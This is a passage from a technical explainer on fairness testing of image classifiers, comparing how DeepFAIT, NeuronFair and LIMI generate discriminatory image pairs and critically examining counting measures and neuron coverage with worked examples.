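Zhang and colleagues did generate thousands of discriminatory pairs with the gradient method, so the linear calculation must leave something out. It ignores curvature. The slope measured at the starting point may not hold over a step of 5 levels, and the real change may be far smaller than 4.8. The calculation also ignores the number of labels. A linear classifier with two labels has only one boundary, so once both images in a pair have crossed it, they receive the same label again. But the face recogniser in DeepFAIT chooses among 2,622 celebrities,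 and the age classifier among nine age bands. If a large step moves both pictures away from the correct name, they may receive two different wrong names. The definition counts this as a discriminatory pair, although the classifier has misidentified both faces.

Curvature also helps the undirected methods. In a linear classifier, noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it. A real network may respond to graininess itself, for example by making less confident predictions for every face, and then the effects of thousands of small changes do not cancel. Experiments are needed to measure how much this narrows the gap of 475 to 1.

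### The gap does not grow

In the four-input table, the scores differed by 3 at the start and after every step. The search moved both scores by the same amount until the boundary fell between them. Finding such a pair is useful, but the search did not produce the larger difference described in DeepFAIT's stated goal.

With a real network the gap can change, since the slopes at x and x′ differ. But the rule about matching signs does not aim to widen it. Consider two pictures with the following invented slopes, where each slope is the rise in loss per level:

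| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at x | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Slope at x′ | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient-based p | +5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |

This step raises the loss by about 2.0 for x and 2.5 for x′, so both pictures move towards the boundary at similar speeds. The rule does not change value 3 because the signs differ there, yet value 3 is the best one for separating the pictures. Raising it by 5 would raise the loss for x by 1.5 and lower the loss for x′ by 1.0.

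Zhang and colleagues explain the rule differently. They argue that where the signs match, the difference between the two gradients is zero, so the output difference is probably at a local minimum and a step in either direction would increase it. I find no support for this in the formula. Value 1 has matching signs, but its slopes are 0.2 and 0.1. Even if the slopes were equal, a small step would change both losses by the same amount and leave the gap unchanged.

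The rule may suit a fairness test better than its explanation suggests. A search that deliberately widened the gap could create a difference that the seed pair did not have, by choosing pixels where the same change affects the classifier's output in opposite ways for the two pictures. Moving both pictures in the same direction relies more on the difference that the attribute edit had already made.

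### The methods add different amounts of change

Anyone comparing the three methods also has to consider that they do not alter the pictures equally. The root mean square, which squares the changes, averages them and takes the square root, gives a typical size per colour value:

| | One step | Largest change in one step | Ten accumulated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random generation | 4.1 | 5 | 12.9 |
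| Gradient-based generation | at most 5 | 5 | at most 50 |
| Gaussian-noise injection | 7 | no limit | 22.1 |

The root mean square of one gradient step depends on how often the signs agree. If they agree for half of the colour values, it is 3.5, which is less than for a random step.

Gaussian noise is about 1.7 times as large as the random perturbation, so if it splits more pairs, the reason may be its size rather than the shape of its distribution. A tester could remove this difference by lowering σ to 4.1 or raising the random step to about 8.6. A single gradient step is no larger than a single step of Gaussian noise. Over ten steps, the gradient perturbation may be much larger, because its steps can all point the same way and add up to a shift of 50 levels. That is a fifth of the range and would be easy to see.

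Clipping can make the perturbation slightly different for the two images in a pair. ADF clips any value that leaves its permitted range. In a table this affects both rows alike, since their unprotected values are identical. But in a pair of photographs, a colour value might be 253 in x and 240 in x′, so adding 5 and clipping at 255 changes x by 2 and x′ by 5. Zhang and colleagues give no clipping rule for DeepFAIT, but an ordinary image file cannot hold a value above 255. The effect is probably minor except in pictures with large areas of pure white or black.

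### NeuronFair starts from the neurons

Zheng and colleagues criticise ADF for calculating its gradient from the classifier's final output, because the gradient may shrink towards zero as it passes back through every layer. However, ADF uses only the gradient's signs, so a slope of 0.000001 still produces a full step. The search stalls only if the computer rounds the slope to exactly zero. For a classifier with two labels and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, that can happen when the log-odds exceed about 17. Very confident classifiers reach such values, and the face detectors in the NeuronFair experiments were right on more than 99.5 percent of pictures, so the concern is reasonable there.

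NeuronFair begins by looking for "biased neurons", meaning neurons whose activity changes a lot when the protected attribute changes. For each neuron k, it averages the absolute difference in activity over the seed pairs:

z_k = average of |a_k(x) − a_k(x′)|

where a_k(x) is the activity of neuron k for picture x. A squashing function, the hyperbolic tangent, then brings each z_k into the range from 0 to 1. For every layer, NeuronFair plots the share of neurons above a threshold as the threshold rises, and selects the layer with the largest area under this curve.

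It counts a neuron in that layer as biased if the neuron's value is above a threshold, which is set to equal the share of neurons above it. For example, if a layer has ten neurons with values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.4 because four of the ten values are above 0.4, and those four neurons are biased. In Zheng and colleagues' example from census data, the threshold is 0.33, and 32.81 percent of the neurons are above it.

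A neuron labelled "biased" may not contribute to discrimination. It may respond strongly to the edit simply because it detects long hair, and the classifier may make little use of that neuron. Zheng and colleagues report that discrimination fell when they set such neurons to zero, which is evidence that the neurons do contribute. But zeroing the most responsive neurons in a layer could also make a classifier less sensitive in general.

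The search then tries to increase the following loss:

J = −Σ m_k × a_k(x′) × log a_k(x)

The sum is over the neurons in the chosen layer. The switch m_k is 1 for every biased neuron and for a random 5 percent of the layer, and 0 for the rest. NeuronFair periodically redraws the random 5 percent so that the search does not keep finding similar cases.

Zheng and colleagues intend this loss to widen the difference in the neurons' activity, which is closer to DeepFAIT's stated goal than DeepFAIT's own gradient rule is. The match is imperfect because the loss also depends on which image activates a neuron more. For one neuron with an activity of 0.1 for x and 0.8 for x′, the loss is 1.84. If the two activities are swapped, the loss is only 0.02, although the difference is just as large. If both activities are 0.37, the loss is 0.37, so it is higher with no difference than with this large difference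 in the wrong direction.

Momentum is the other addition. Each step combines the new gradient with a tenth of the accumulated earlier ones:

g_new = 0.1 × g_old + ∇J

NeuronFair does this separately for x and x′ and adds the two results to get a direction. A colour value with slopes of 0.3 and −0.2 therefore gets an upward push of 0.1, whereas DeepFAIT's rule would leave it unchanged. The momentum is weak because a gradient from two steps back has a weight of only a hundredth. On tables, however, NeuronFair takes the sign of the result, so even that small contribution produces a full step if the new gradient is zero.

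For images, Zheng and colleagues multiply the combined gradient itself, rather than its sign, by 0.15, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. The change therefore depends on the size of the gradient, so the 0.15 is not comparable with DeepFAIT's step of 5 levels. A combined gradient of 0.01 changes a colour value by 0.0015, or about 0.4 of a level, while a large gradient changes it much more. They report that the perturbations were much smaller overall than those of ADF. Smaller steps alone could reduce overshooting, so an advantage of NeuronFair over ADF on images need not come from the biased neurons.

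They also leave out the local stage, in which the version for tabular data gathers many more cases around each discriminatory pair. With images, this stage would produce near-copies that differ in only a few pixels and add little when a developer retrains the detector.

### LIMI moves to the boundary in one step

NeuronFair still needs the classifier's weights and changes pixels one by one. LIMI, by Xiao and colleagues, instead searches the face generator's latent space and needs only the classifier's predictions and confidence scores.

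LIMI starts by building a surrogate, a simple stand-in for the classifier's decision boundary:

1. Draw random latent vectors and generate a picture (or, for tables, a row) from each. In the main experiments, on tables, Xiao and colleagues drew a million.
2. Run the classifier on all of them and keep those with a confidence above 0.7.
3. Balance the two labels by repeating cases of the rarer one.
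4. Fit a hyperplane u·z + c = 0 that separates the latent vectors with one label from those with the other, where u has length 1.

The third and fourth steps are routine. The reason for the confidence threshold is less obvious, since it discards the cases nearest the boundary. Xiao and colleagues argue that those cases lie where the boundary bends in ways a flat surface cannot match, and that the confident cases better show the boundary's general position.

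LIMI then moves each random vector z straight onto the hyperplane:

z₀ = z − (u·z + c)u

The real boundary is curved, so z₀ may not lie on it. LIMI therefore also tries a point 0.3 units to either side, z₀ + 0.3u and z₀ − 0.3u. For each point, it edits the attribute to make a partner, generates both images and compares the predictions. It stops at the first point that gives a discriminatory pair. The search is fast because it does not iterate.

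A two-dimensional example shows what happens to a pair. Suppose the classifier predicts "smiling" when the first coordinate is above 1, so u = (1, 0) and c = −1. The point z = (4, 3) is 3 units from this boundary and moves to z₀ = (1, 3). Let the gender hyperplane have w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −0.8. The signed distance from it to z₀ is 0.6 + 2.4 − 0.8 = 2.2, so the reflection gives

z₀′ = (1, 3) − 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.64, −0.52)

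The original face is on the smile boundary, and its partner is 2.64 units inside "not smiling". The candidate at (1.3, 3) is just inside "smiling", and its partner is again well inside "not smiling", so the pair is discriminatory.

In this example, the split occurs because the two hyperplanes are not at right angles. Every face that starts on the smile boundary and on the "positive" side of the gender hyperplane gets a partner on the "not smiling" side. The angle may come from the classifier's use of gender or from the generator's unwanted changes to the smile, and LIMI cannot distinguish between these causes.

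LIMI also differs from methods that add one shared pixel change, p, to both pictures. It picks the face first and edits the attribute afterwards, so a tester cannot recover a seed pair by subtracting p. But both pictures remain outputs of the face generator, without the speckle that pixel methods add.

Xiao and colleagues report how well a fitted hyperplane, or flat surface, approximates a neural network's decision boundary for tabular data, but not for the smile detector. The hyperplane ranked a random case with one label above a random case with the other 84 to 86 percent of the time on three datasets and 68 percent of the time on a small credit dataset. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. The fit is rough but useful, because on census data, replacing the fitted hyperplane with a random one cut the average number of discriminatory cases found from 56,637 to 8,418.

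## How are discriminatory pairs counted, and what does coverage add?

Researchers usually compare generators by the number of discriminatory pairs each one finds. But this number grows with the length of the search and depends on how different two pairs must be to count separately, so most papers also report other measures. DeepFAIT adds coverage, which measures how varied the network's internal activations are across a set of pairs, regardless of its predictions.

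### Five ways to count

| Measure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of discriminatory pairs | distinct pairs with two different predictions | How many failures did the search collect? |
| Success rate | discriminatory pairs ÷ all distinct pairs generated | How often did an attempt succeed? |
| Speed | seconds per 1,000 discriminatory pairs | How much computing time does a failure cost? |
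| Natural flip rate | seed pairs with different predictions ÷ all seed pairs | How often does the attribute edit alone change the answer? |
| Counterfactual disparity | the same share, for pairs that people have checked | How often does a good edit alone change the answer? |

The first three measures describe a search, and Zheng and colleagues use them to compare NeuronFair with earlier methods. The last two describe how a classifier behaves on a particular set of photographs.

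The search measures can disagree widely. One of the tests in the NeuronFair paper uses Adult, a census table from which a classifier predicts income, with gender as the protected attribute. It includes EIDIG, a 2021 refinement of ADF. Dividing the number of discriminatory pairs by the success rate gives the number of pairs each method generated:

| | Discriminatory pairs | Success rate | Pairs generated | Seconds per 1,000 |
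|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 1,995 | 8.35% | about 23,900 | 346 |
| ADF | 33,365 | 16.42% | about 203,200 | 298 |
| EIDIG | 57,386 | 27.24% | about 210,700 | 156 |
| NeuronFair | 122,370 | 28.19% | about 434,100 | 122 |

ADF found about 17 times as many discriminatory pairs as Aequitas, but its success rate was only twice as high. The rest of the difference comes from ADF generating 8.5 times as many pairs. ADF found discriminatory pairs only about 1.2 times as fast. If these speeds held throughout, Aequitas ran for less than 12 minutes and ADF for about two and three quarter hours. Similarly, NeuronFair found twice as many discriminatory pairs as EIDIG with nearly the same success rate.

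Zheng and colleagues also ran a comparison in which each method generated 1,000 distinct cases. In the broad first stage, Aequitas found 35 discriminatory pairs and ADF found 261, or 7.5 times as many. In the local stage, which searches around a known discriminatory row, Aequitas averaged 57 pairs per starting row and ADF averaged 128, or 2.2 times as many. ADF's advantage on this one table can therefore be accurately reported as 1.2, 2, 2.2, 7.5 or 17 times, depending on the comparison used.

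The choice depends on the purpose. A developer who wants examples for retraining may care most about the time per pair. Someone comparing search strategies needs to give each the same number of attempts or the same amount of time, because the raw count doesn't account for differences in either.

### Duplicates and near-copies

Zheng and colleagues remove duplicates before counting. This matters for tables, because a search that moves values up and down by 1 often returns to a row it has already tried. It makes almost no difference for photographs, because two draws of Gaussian noise over 150,528 colour values will practically never be identical, so every draw counts as a distinct pair.

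Suppose a seed pair is so close to the decision boundary that one noise draw in ten splits it. A tester who draws noise 10,000 times will collect about 1,000 distinct discriminatory pairs, but they all show the same person with slightly different speckle and reveal one weak spot in the classifier. A second tester who splits 1,000 different seed pairs once each gets the same count but learns much more. Reporting how many seed pairs split at least once would distinguish the two cases.

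For tabular data, Zheng and colleagues measure diversity with a ratio. They draw a small region around each discriminatory case from NeuronFair and calculate the share of another method's cases that fall inside any of these regions. They then swap the two methods, repeat the calculation, and divide the first share by the second. With a small radius, the ratio was about 1.38 against ADF and 6.24 against Aequitas, so NeuronFair's cases covered a larger share of each method's cases than that method's covered of NeuronFair's. The ratio doesn't show how large either share is. Shares of 69 and 50 percent would give 1.38, but so would shares of 6.9 and 5 percent, which would mean the two methods had found almost entirely different failures.

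Papers also differ in what they count as one failure. Du and Chen count both rows of a discriminatory pair, so two such pairs make four "discriminatory instances". Counting is also harder when an attribute has several values. Four images of the same chef, each with a different apparent race, form six possible pairs. If the classifier labels one image differently from the other three, three of those pairs are discriminatory, but they all come from one chef and one differing label.

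### Why a search count is not a rate

A search deliberately goes where failures are likely, so its results do not show how common they are elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues also tested randomly sampled rows, which makes the difference visible:

| Table and protected attribute | Random rows that were discriminatory | NeuronFair's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 2.88% | 28.19% |
| Bank marketing, age | 1.38% | 47.76% |
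| COMPAS (legal records), race | 2.03% | 1.62% |

In random rows, the bank classifier discriminated about half as often as the income classifier, although its success rate makes it look much worse. On the COMPAS table, the guided search had a lower success rate than random sampling, so a success rate is not a reliable upper limit on how often a classifier discriminates in random rows.

The random figure is closer to a population rate, but it still describes possible rows, not actual people. Filling in each column at random produces many combinations that few or no applicants have. The raw count is even less informative about the whole space. For the 19-column table that Du and Chen mention, a million discriminatory rows would be less than a billionth of the possible rows.

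Finding no discriminatory pairs is also weak evidence of fairness unless the sample was random. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) warns that a test that detects no discrimination does not generally guarantee a fair model. If a tester checks 3,000 randomly chosen pairs and finds none that are discriminatory, the true share of discriminatory pairs is probably below 0.1 percent (with 95 percent confidence). A guided search that finds none gives no such limit, because it may have missed the inputs where discrimination occurs.

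### Flip rates for photographs

Photographs have no useful equivalent of random rows, so Zhang and colleagues measure a classifier's fairness on the edited test photographs, before any shared perturbation. Their "fairness score" is the percentage of seed pairs whose two predictions match. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the natural flip rate, so a score of 89 percent means the attribute edit alone changed 11 percent of the predictions.

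This is the most useful of the simple measures for learning how a classifier treats ordinary photographs. However, it also counts flips caused by faulty edits, such as one that changes a celebrity's identity. Counterfactual disparity reduces this problem by leaving out the edits that people reject.

Rejecting pairs leaves a small sample. Jung and colleagues found disparities of 10.26 and 18.06 percent for ordinary classifiers, but these figures come from only 230 and 144 accepted pairs, or about 24 and 26 changed answers. The margin of error from sampling alone is about 4 percentage points for the first figure and 6 for the second. The accepted pairs may also differ from the rejected ones, for instance in pose or lighting, so even a precise figure would not describe all the photographs.

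Neither rate is comparable between tasks, because a network's answer can change in many more ways when there are 2,622 possible names than when the only options are "smiling" and "not smiling". Both rates also count every change equally, so a pair with smile probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 counts as much as one with 0.99 and 0.01.

### From lines of code to pairs of images

Coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where it usually means the share of a program's lines that the tests have run. If no test runs a line, the tests will miss any mistake there. Line coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, because the computer runs much the same code for every picture and the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

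*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement, defined as the share of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that classify handwritten digits, the full standard test set of 10,000 images covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons. This suggested that a large test set could leave much of a network unexamined.

DeepFAIT measures coverage on pairs of images instead of single images. To measure how much of the possible range of differences a set of pairs has reached, Zhang and colleagues select neurons in the network, compare their activity for x and x′, and sort the results into bins.

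### Selecting the neurons

For each neuron, Zhang and colleagues calculate the absolute difference between its activity for x and for x′ in every seed pair. They then split the pairs by whether the two predictions match. If the differences are generally larger in one group, they call the neuron fairness-related. NeuronFair instead calls a neuron "biased" if it responds strongly to the edit, whether or not the prediction changes.

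The comparison uses the Kruskal–Wallis test, which replaces the differences with their ranks. With N pairs ranked from the smallest difference (1) to the largest (N), the statistic is

H = 12 / (N(N + 1)) × (R₀²/n₀ + R₁²/n₁) − 3(N + 1)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups and R₀ and R₁ are the sums of their ranks. The neuron passes if H is above about 3.84, a value that chance alone would exceed 5 percent of the time in a large sample.

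Suppose a neuron's activity differs by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in three pairs with matching predictions and by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three discriminatory pairs. The rank sums are 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 4 + 5 + 6 = 15, so

H = 12/42 × (36/3 + 225/3) − 21 = 3.86

and the neuron just passes. (Six pairs are too few for the threshold to be accurate, but the arithmetic is the same for thousands.)

This selection excludes few neurons. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, called FC7, 3,471 of the 4,096 neurons passed for race and 3,272 for gender. In one convolutional layer, all 512 passed for race. This is partly because the sample is large, and H grows with the number of pairs. If the two groups separated as cleanly in 6,000 pairs as in the example, H would be about 4,500, so even a very slight separation is enough to raise H above 3.84.

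The result also follows partly from the method, because a discriminatory pair is defined as one whose outputs differ, and the network calculates its outputs from these neurons. Most of the neurons will therefore differ more in discriminatory pairs, whatever they detect. The size of H is more informative than whether it passes the threshold. Most neurons had low H values and a few had very high ones, up to 9,309 for race and 646 for gender in FC7.

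### Five measures of difference

Zhang and colleagues compare the two activity patterns in five ways. An invented layer with four fairness-related neurons is enough to calculate all of them:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity for x | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Activity for x′ | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The Tanimoto coefficient depends only on whether each neuron is active. It is the number of neurons active for both images divided by the number active for at least one. Here, neurons 1 and 4 are active for both images and all four neurons are active for at least one, so the coefficient is 2/4 = 0.50.

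Cosine similarity also uses the strength of the activity. It multiplies the two values for each neuron, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists of values:

(4×5 + 3×0 + 0×2 + 1×4) / (√26 × √45) = 24/34.2 = 0.70

If every neuron became twice as active for x′, the cosine would not change, because it compares only the proportions.

Spearman correlation uses the neurons' ranks from least to most active, which are 4, 3, 1, 2 for x and 4, 1, 2, 3 for x′. The rank differences are 0, 2, −1 and −1, and their squares add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 6×6/(4×15) = 0.40.

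The other two measures work on single neurons. Absolute distance is the difference between the two activities, which is 1 for neuron 1 and 3 for neuron 4. Relative distance is the larger activity divided by the smaller, which is 1.25 and 4 for the same neurons. Zhang and colleagues calculate these distances only where both images activate the neuron, so neurons 2 and 3 have neither. This omission is strange, because a neuron that switches off when the person's gender changes seems to be what a fairness tester is looking for.

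### From differences to coverage

The last step divides the possible range of each measure into 1,000 equal bins. Coverage is the share of bins that contain at least one pair. The range is 0 to 1 for the Tanimoto coefficient and cosine similarity, and −1 to 1 for Spearman correlation. For the distances, each of the ten most fairness-related neurons in a layer has its own 1,000 bins, with an upper limit taken from the training data.

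With only ten bins, four pairs with cosine similarities of 0.70, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97 would have a coverage of 20 percent, because they fall in two bins, 0.7 to 0.8 and 0.9 to 1.0. Another thousand pairs between 0.9 and 1.0 would not increase coverage, but one pair at 0.55 would raise it to 30 percent.

A pair can increase coverage whether or not the classifier gives its two images different labels, because none of the five formulas includes a prediction. Coverage thus increases with the variety of internal differences, regardless of how many pairs are discriminatory or how serious the discrimination is. For example, if a thousand discriminatory pairs all have the same cosine similarity, they fill one bin and add less coverage than fifty harmless pairs whose similarities fall in fifty different bins.

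For VGG-16 and gender, pairs can cover more than half of the bins without any discrimination. In FC7, 10,000 pairs with matching predictions filled 69.5 percent of the Tanimoto bins and 61.0 percent of the cosine bins. Adding the discriminatory seed pairs raised these figures to 78.3 and 78.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues take such increases as evidence that the measures can identify discriminatory pairs.

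But coverage was almost certain to increase. A filled bin stays filled, so extra pairs can never lower coverage, and a larger set will usually reach a few more rare bins. If one pair in 10,000 falls in a certain bin, a set of 10,000 pairs has a 63 percent chance of filling it, and a set of 20,000 has an 86 percent chance. Zhang and colleagues do not report the natural control, which would be to add an equal number of new pairs with matching predictions and see whether coverage rises less.

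Coverage of 100 percent isn't a realistic goal either. Half of the Spearman bins are for negative correlations, where the neurons most active for the original photograph tend to be the least active for the edited one. Two nearly identical pictures of a face may rarely or never produce a negative correlation, which probably helps explain why the matching pairs filled only 34.3 percent of the Spearman bins in FC7.

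### Shallow layers respond less

Coverage also depends on the layer. Adding the discriminatory seed pairs changed it as follows, from the deepest of four VGG-16 layers to the shallowest:

| Layer | Tanimoto coverage, matching pairs only | With discriminatory seed pairs | Rise in absolute-distance coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC7 | 69.5% | 78.3% | 9.69 points |
| FC6 | 57.6% | 65.0% | 7.87 points |
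| Conv5_3 | 16.4% | 17.6% | 7.03 points |
| Conv4_2 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.95 points |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that deeper layers extract more information about identity, and recommend measuring coverage there. This is plausible and fits the steady decline in the last column. But the figure of 0.2 percent, or two bins out of 1,000, may result from how the paper counts neurons. It lists 512 for each of several convolutional layers, which is the number of feature detectors, not the much larger number of positions at which they operate. If the calculation averages each detector over the whole picture, nearly all of them will be active for any face, and the Tanimoto coefficient will stay close to 1 for almost every pair.

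### Forty altered networks

In their main validation, Zhang and colleagues tested whether coverage is related to fairness. They made 40 altered copies of the VGG-16 face recogniser, ten with each of four techniques: adding noise to weights, shuffling weights, switching neurons and inverting a neuron's activity. The copies still recognised 94.00 to 97.28 percent of the faces. Their fairness scores for gender ranged from 64.37 to 89.10 percent, so their natural flip rates ranged from about 11 to 36 percent.

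They then measured coverage in FC7 with 10,000 pairs that had matching predictions. Across the 40 networks, coverage correlated strongly with the fairness score on all five measures. The correlations were positive for the three layer measures, at 0.85 or higher, and negative for the two neuron distances, at −0.69 and −0.90.

Zhang and colleagues explain the positive correlations by saying that a fairer network can tolerate larger internal differences without changing its prediction. They explain the negative ones by saying that a fair network has small differences between its neurons' outputs. Both could be true, since the layer measures and the distances capture different things. Together, however, the explanations would have been hard to refute, because they predict that fair networks show both larger and smaller internal differences.

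The choice of pairs may account for part of the positive result. If Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with matching predictions separately for each network, more of the pairs with large internal differences would have been excluded in the less fair networks, because their predictions differed. The remaining pairs would be more alike and fill fewer bins. This could produce positive correlations even if coverage reveals nothing new about fairness, though it would not explain the negative correlations for the distances.

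This experiment also does not match the purpose of coverage, which is to show whether one set of tests is more thorough than another for the same classifier. The validation uses one kind of test set and changes the classifier. It shows that coverage can help predict a network's natural flip rate, but a tester who has edited the photographs and sorted them into matching and discriminatory pairs can already calculate that rate.

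### Does higher coverage find more failures?

Several studies have used the more relevant design for single images, and most of their results are discouraging. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calculated the correlation between coverage and the number of faults revealed across many subsets of test images, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

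*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) tested a VGG-16 network on 200 sets of 1,000 images each and measured a stricter form of coverage, based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Sets with a larger share of adversarial images tended to have lower coverage of this kind (correlation −0.54).

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) deliberately raised coverage by adding a term to two standard adversarial attacks that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons. They generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the attacks' success, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Coverage was also negatively correlated with the naturalness of the images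 in 44 of 64 results. Less natural images would be a particular drawback for face tests, because a classifier's response to an unnatural picture is weak evidence of how it treats real people.

Earlier researchers found that high-coverage tests revealed many failures, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the failures probably came from the adversarial search that produced the tests, and that the high coverage was incidental. The same could apply to DeepFAIT, because gradient-based generation pushes pairs towards the decision boundary, which changes predictions and also produces unusual internal activity.

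In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested language models, including Llama-2, BERT and T5, with the kind of control that DeepFAIT lacks. They added one of two kinds of text to a set that the models handled correctly: adversarial texts, which changed the model's prediction, or texts with similar small alterations that left the prediction unchanged. The adversarial texts added only 0.32 percent more coverage than the other altered texts, averaged over all the measures.

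One measure records whether activity goes outside the range seen in training. For models with Llama-2's type of architecture, harmless alterations raised it by 21.6 percentage points and adversarial ones by 22.1. Without the harmless alterations as a control, the 22.1-point increase would have looked like strong sensitivity to errors. Errors did have an extra effect, which was statistically significant in about half of the comparisons, but nearly all of the increase occurred with new inputs of any kind.

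Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that coverage and fault-finding are different. A test set of only edge cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out ordinary cases. They also defend the fixed bins that DeepFAIT shares with older measures. With fixed bins, coverage cannot fall as tests are added, and the order of the tests makes no difference. NLC, a more recent measure without bins, can fall as the test set grows. Its creators proposed updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests.

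None of these experiments tested DeepFAIT's own measures. Zhang and colleagues knew of earlier studies that had found only a limited correlation between coverage and robustness, and they point out that their measures compare two similar images instead of describing one. These studies leave open whether this makes coverage a better guide to failures, because none of them compared many sets of image pairs on the same classifier.

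### What coverage can still do

The critics do not dismiss coverage entirely. Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider it useless and warn mainly against making it the goal of test generation. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (2025) found that some of the measures indicate how comprehensive a test set is, although they were not robust enough. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, coverage followed the diversity of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and the balance between categories in 30 of 33.

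A measure of variety could be valuable here because near-copies easily inflate the simple counts. If a thousand discriminatory pairs fill only a handful of bins, the tester has reason to suspect that they all show the same failure. High coverage doesn't prove that the pairs involve many different people, however. Kim and colleagues note that a network can treat noisy copies of a few images as new and diverse, even though a person would call them duplicates. A tester can check how many people are involved more reliably by counting the seed photographs.

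Zhang and colleagues tested whether similarity measures could help choose which discriminatory pairs to add when retraining a classifier. They divided the range of each measure into equal sections and drew the same number of pairs from each section, keeping 10 percent of the generated pairs. On the age classifier, selection by cosine similarity improved fairness more than random selection did, by 5.15 percent for race and 4.08 percent for gender. Selection by the Tanimoto coefficient did worse than random selection, by 1.16 percent for race and 1.73 percent for gender.

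## Which method revealed more unfair behaviour in image classifiers?

DeepFAIT compares the three methods directly on images, and gradient-based pairs usually raised coverage the most. But Zhang and colleagues do not report how many discriminatory pairs each method found or how many attempts it needed, so their results do not show which method finds the most. NeuronFair and LIMI report counts for images, but neither includes a random or Gaussian-noise baseline for comparison.

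### Coverage under the three methods

Zhang and colleagues tested their VGG-16 face recogniser on VGGFace and their ResNet-50 age classifier, which has nine age bands, on FairFace. They edited race and gender separately for each model, giving four settings. In each setting, they measured coverage in the last hidden layer for pairs with matching predictions, then added one of four sets of discriminatory pairs and measured coverage again. One set held natural discriminatory pairs, where the attribute edit alone had changed the prediction. The other three came from gradient-based generation, random generation and Gaussian-noise injection. Each set had up to 10,000 randomly selected pairs, and the results are averages over five repeats.

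Two of the five coverage measures give a good idea of the pattern (all figures are percentages):

| Task and edited attribute | Measure | Matching pairs only | With natural pairs | With gradient pairs | With random pairs | With noise pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, race | Cosine | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.5 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| Celebrities, race | Absolute distance | 30.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 48.0 | 44.4 |
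| Celebrities, gender | Cosine | 61.0 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 77.7 | 69.5 |
| Celebrities, gender | Absolute distance | 31.0 | 40.7 | 37.4 | 39.3 | 39.9 |
| Age, race | Cosine | 32.5 | 46.1 | 82.0 | 79.8 | 40.9 |
| Age, race | Absolute distance | 23.4 | 31.1 | 58.5 | 41.6 | 28.2 |
| Age, gender | Cosine | 27.5 | 46.1 | 80.1 | 57.3 | 35.8 |
| Age, gender | Absolute distance | 32.3 | 45.4 | 81.9 | 37.6 | 37.2 |

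Gradient pairs had the highest coverage in 15 of the 20 comparisons (five measures in each of four settings), random pairs in three and noise pairs in two. Gradient pairs came first in nine of the ten comparisons on the age classifier, but in only six of the ten on the face recogniser.

A tally treats every win alike, although one of the gradient's wins was by 0.2 percentage points and another by 44. Averaging the rise in coverage over the five measures gives a rough idea of the size of the differences:

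| Average rise, in percentage points | Natural | Gradient | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, race | 11.7 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| Celebrities, gender | 11.2 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 8.1 |
| Age, race | 8.0 | 32.7 | 24.3 | 6.1 |
| Age, gender | 11.3 | 34.0 | 13.9 | 5.4 |

On this count, random generation did slightly better than the gradient method for race on the face recogniser, even though the gradient method did better on three of the five measures there. The 20 comparisons are also far from independent, because they involve only two networks and three of the measures tend to rise and fall together. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the results varied across the five repeats, so some of the narrow differences may be due to chance.

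The results for Gaussian noise are more surprising. Noise pairs added less coverage than natural pairs in 15 of the 20 comparisons, and less than random pairs in 18. A single noise step is about 1.7 times as large as a single random step, so the size of one step can't explain the order. Perhaps the random steps accumulated over the ten iterations while each noise draw started again from the seed pair, which would make the final random perturbation larger. Low coverage doesn't necessarily make noise a worse choice, because it is the closest of the three perturbations to what a real camera does, and pairs that look like ordinary photographs may well produce ordinary internal activity.

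For gender on the face recogniser, gradient pairs added less absolute-distance coverage than natural pairs did in all four layers that Zhang and colleagues examined. On the age classifier, however, gradient pairs raised the same measure from 32.3 to 81.9 percent. The gradient rule moves both images towards the decision boundary without trying to push them apart, which could explain the low figure on the face recogniser but not the large increase on the age classifier.

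### A different measure reverses the order

Zhang and colleagues also calculated coverage with DeepImportance, a measure another team published in 2020. It takes the ten neurons that contribute most to the predictions, sorts the activity of each into groups, and counts how many of the possible combinations the test images produce. VGG-16 has 131,072 such combinations and ResNet-50 has 1,024.

| DeepImportance coverage | Matching pairs only | With gradient pairs | With random pairs | With noise pairs |
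|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, race | 0.78% | 1.35% | 1.42% | 1.23% |
| Celebrities, gender | 0.93% | 1.26% | 1.38% | 1.35% |
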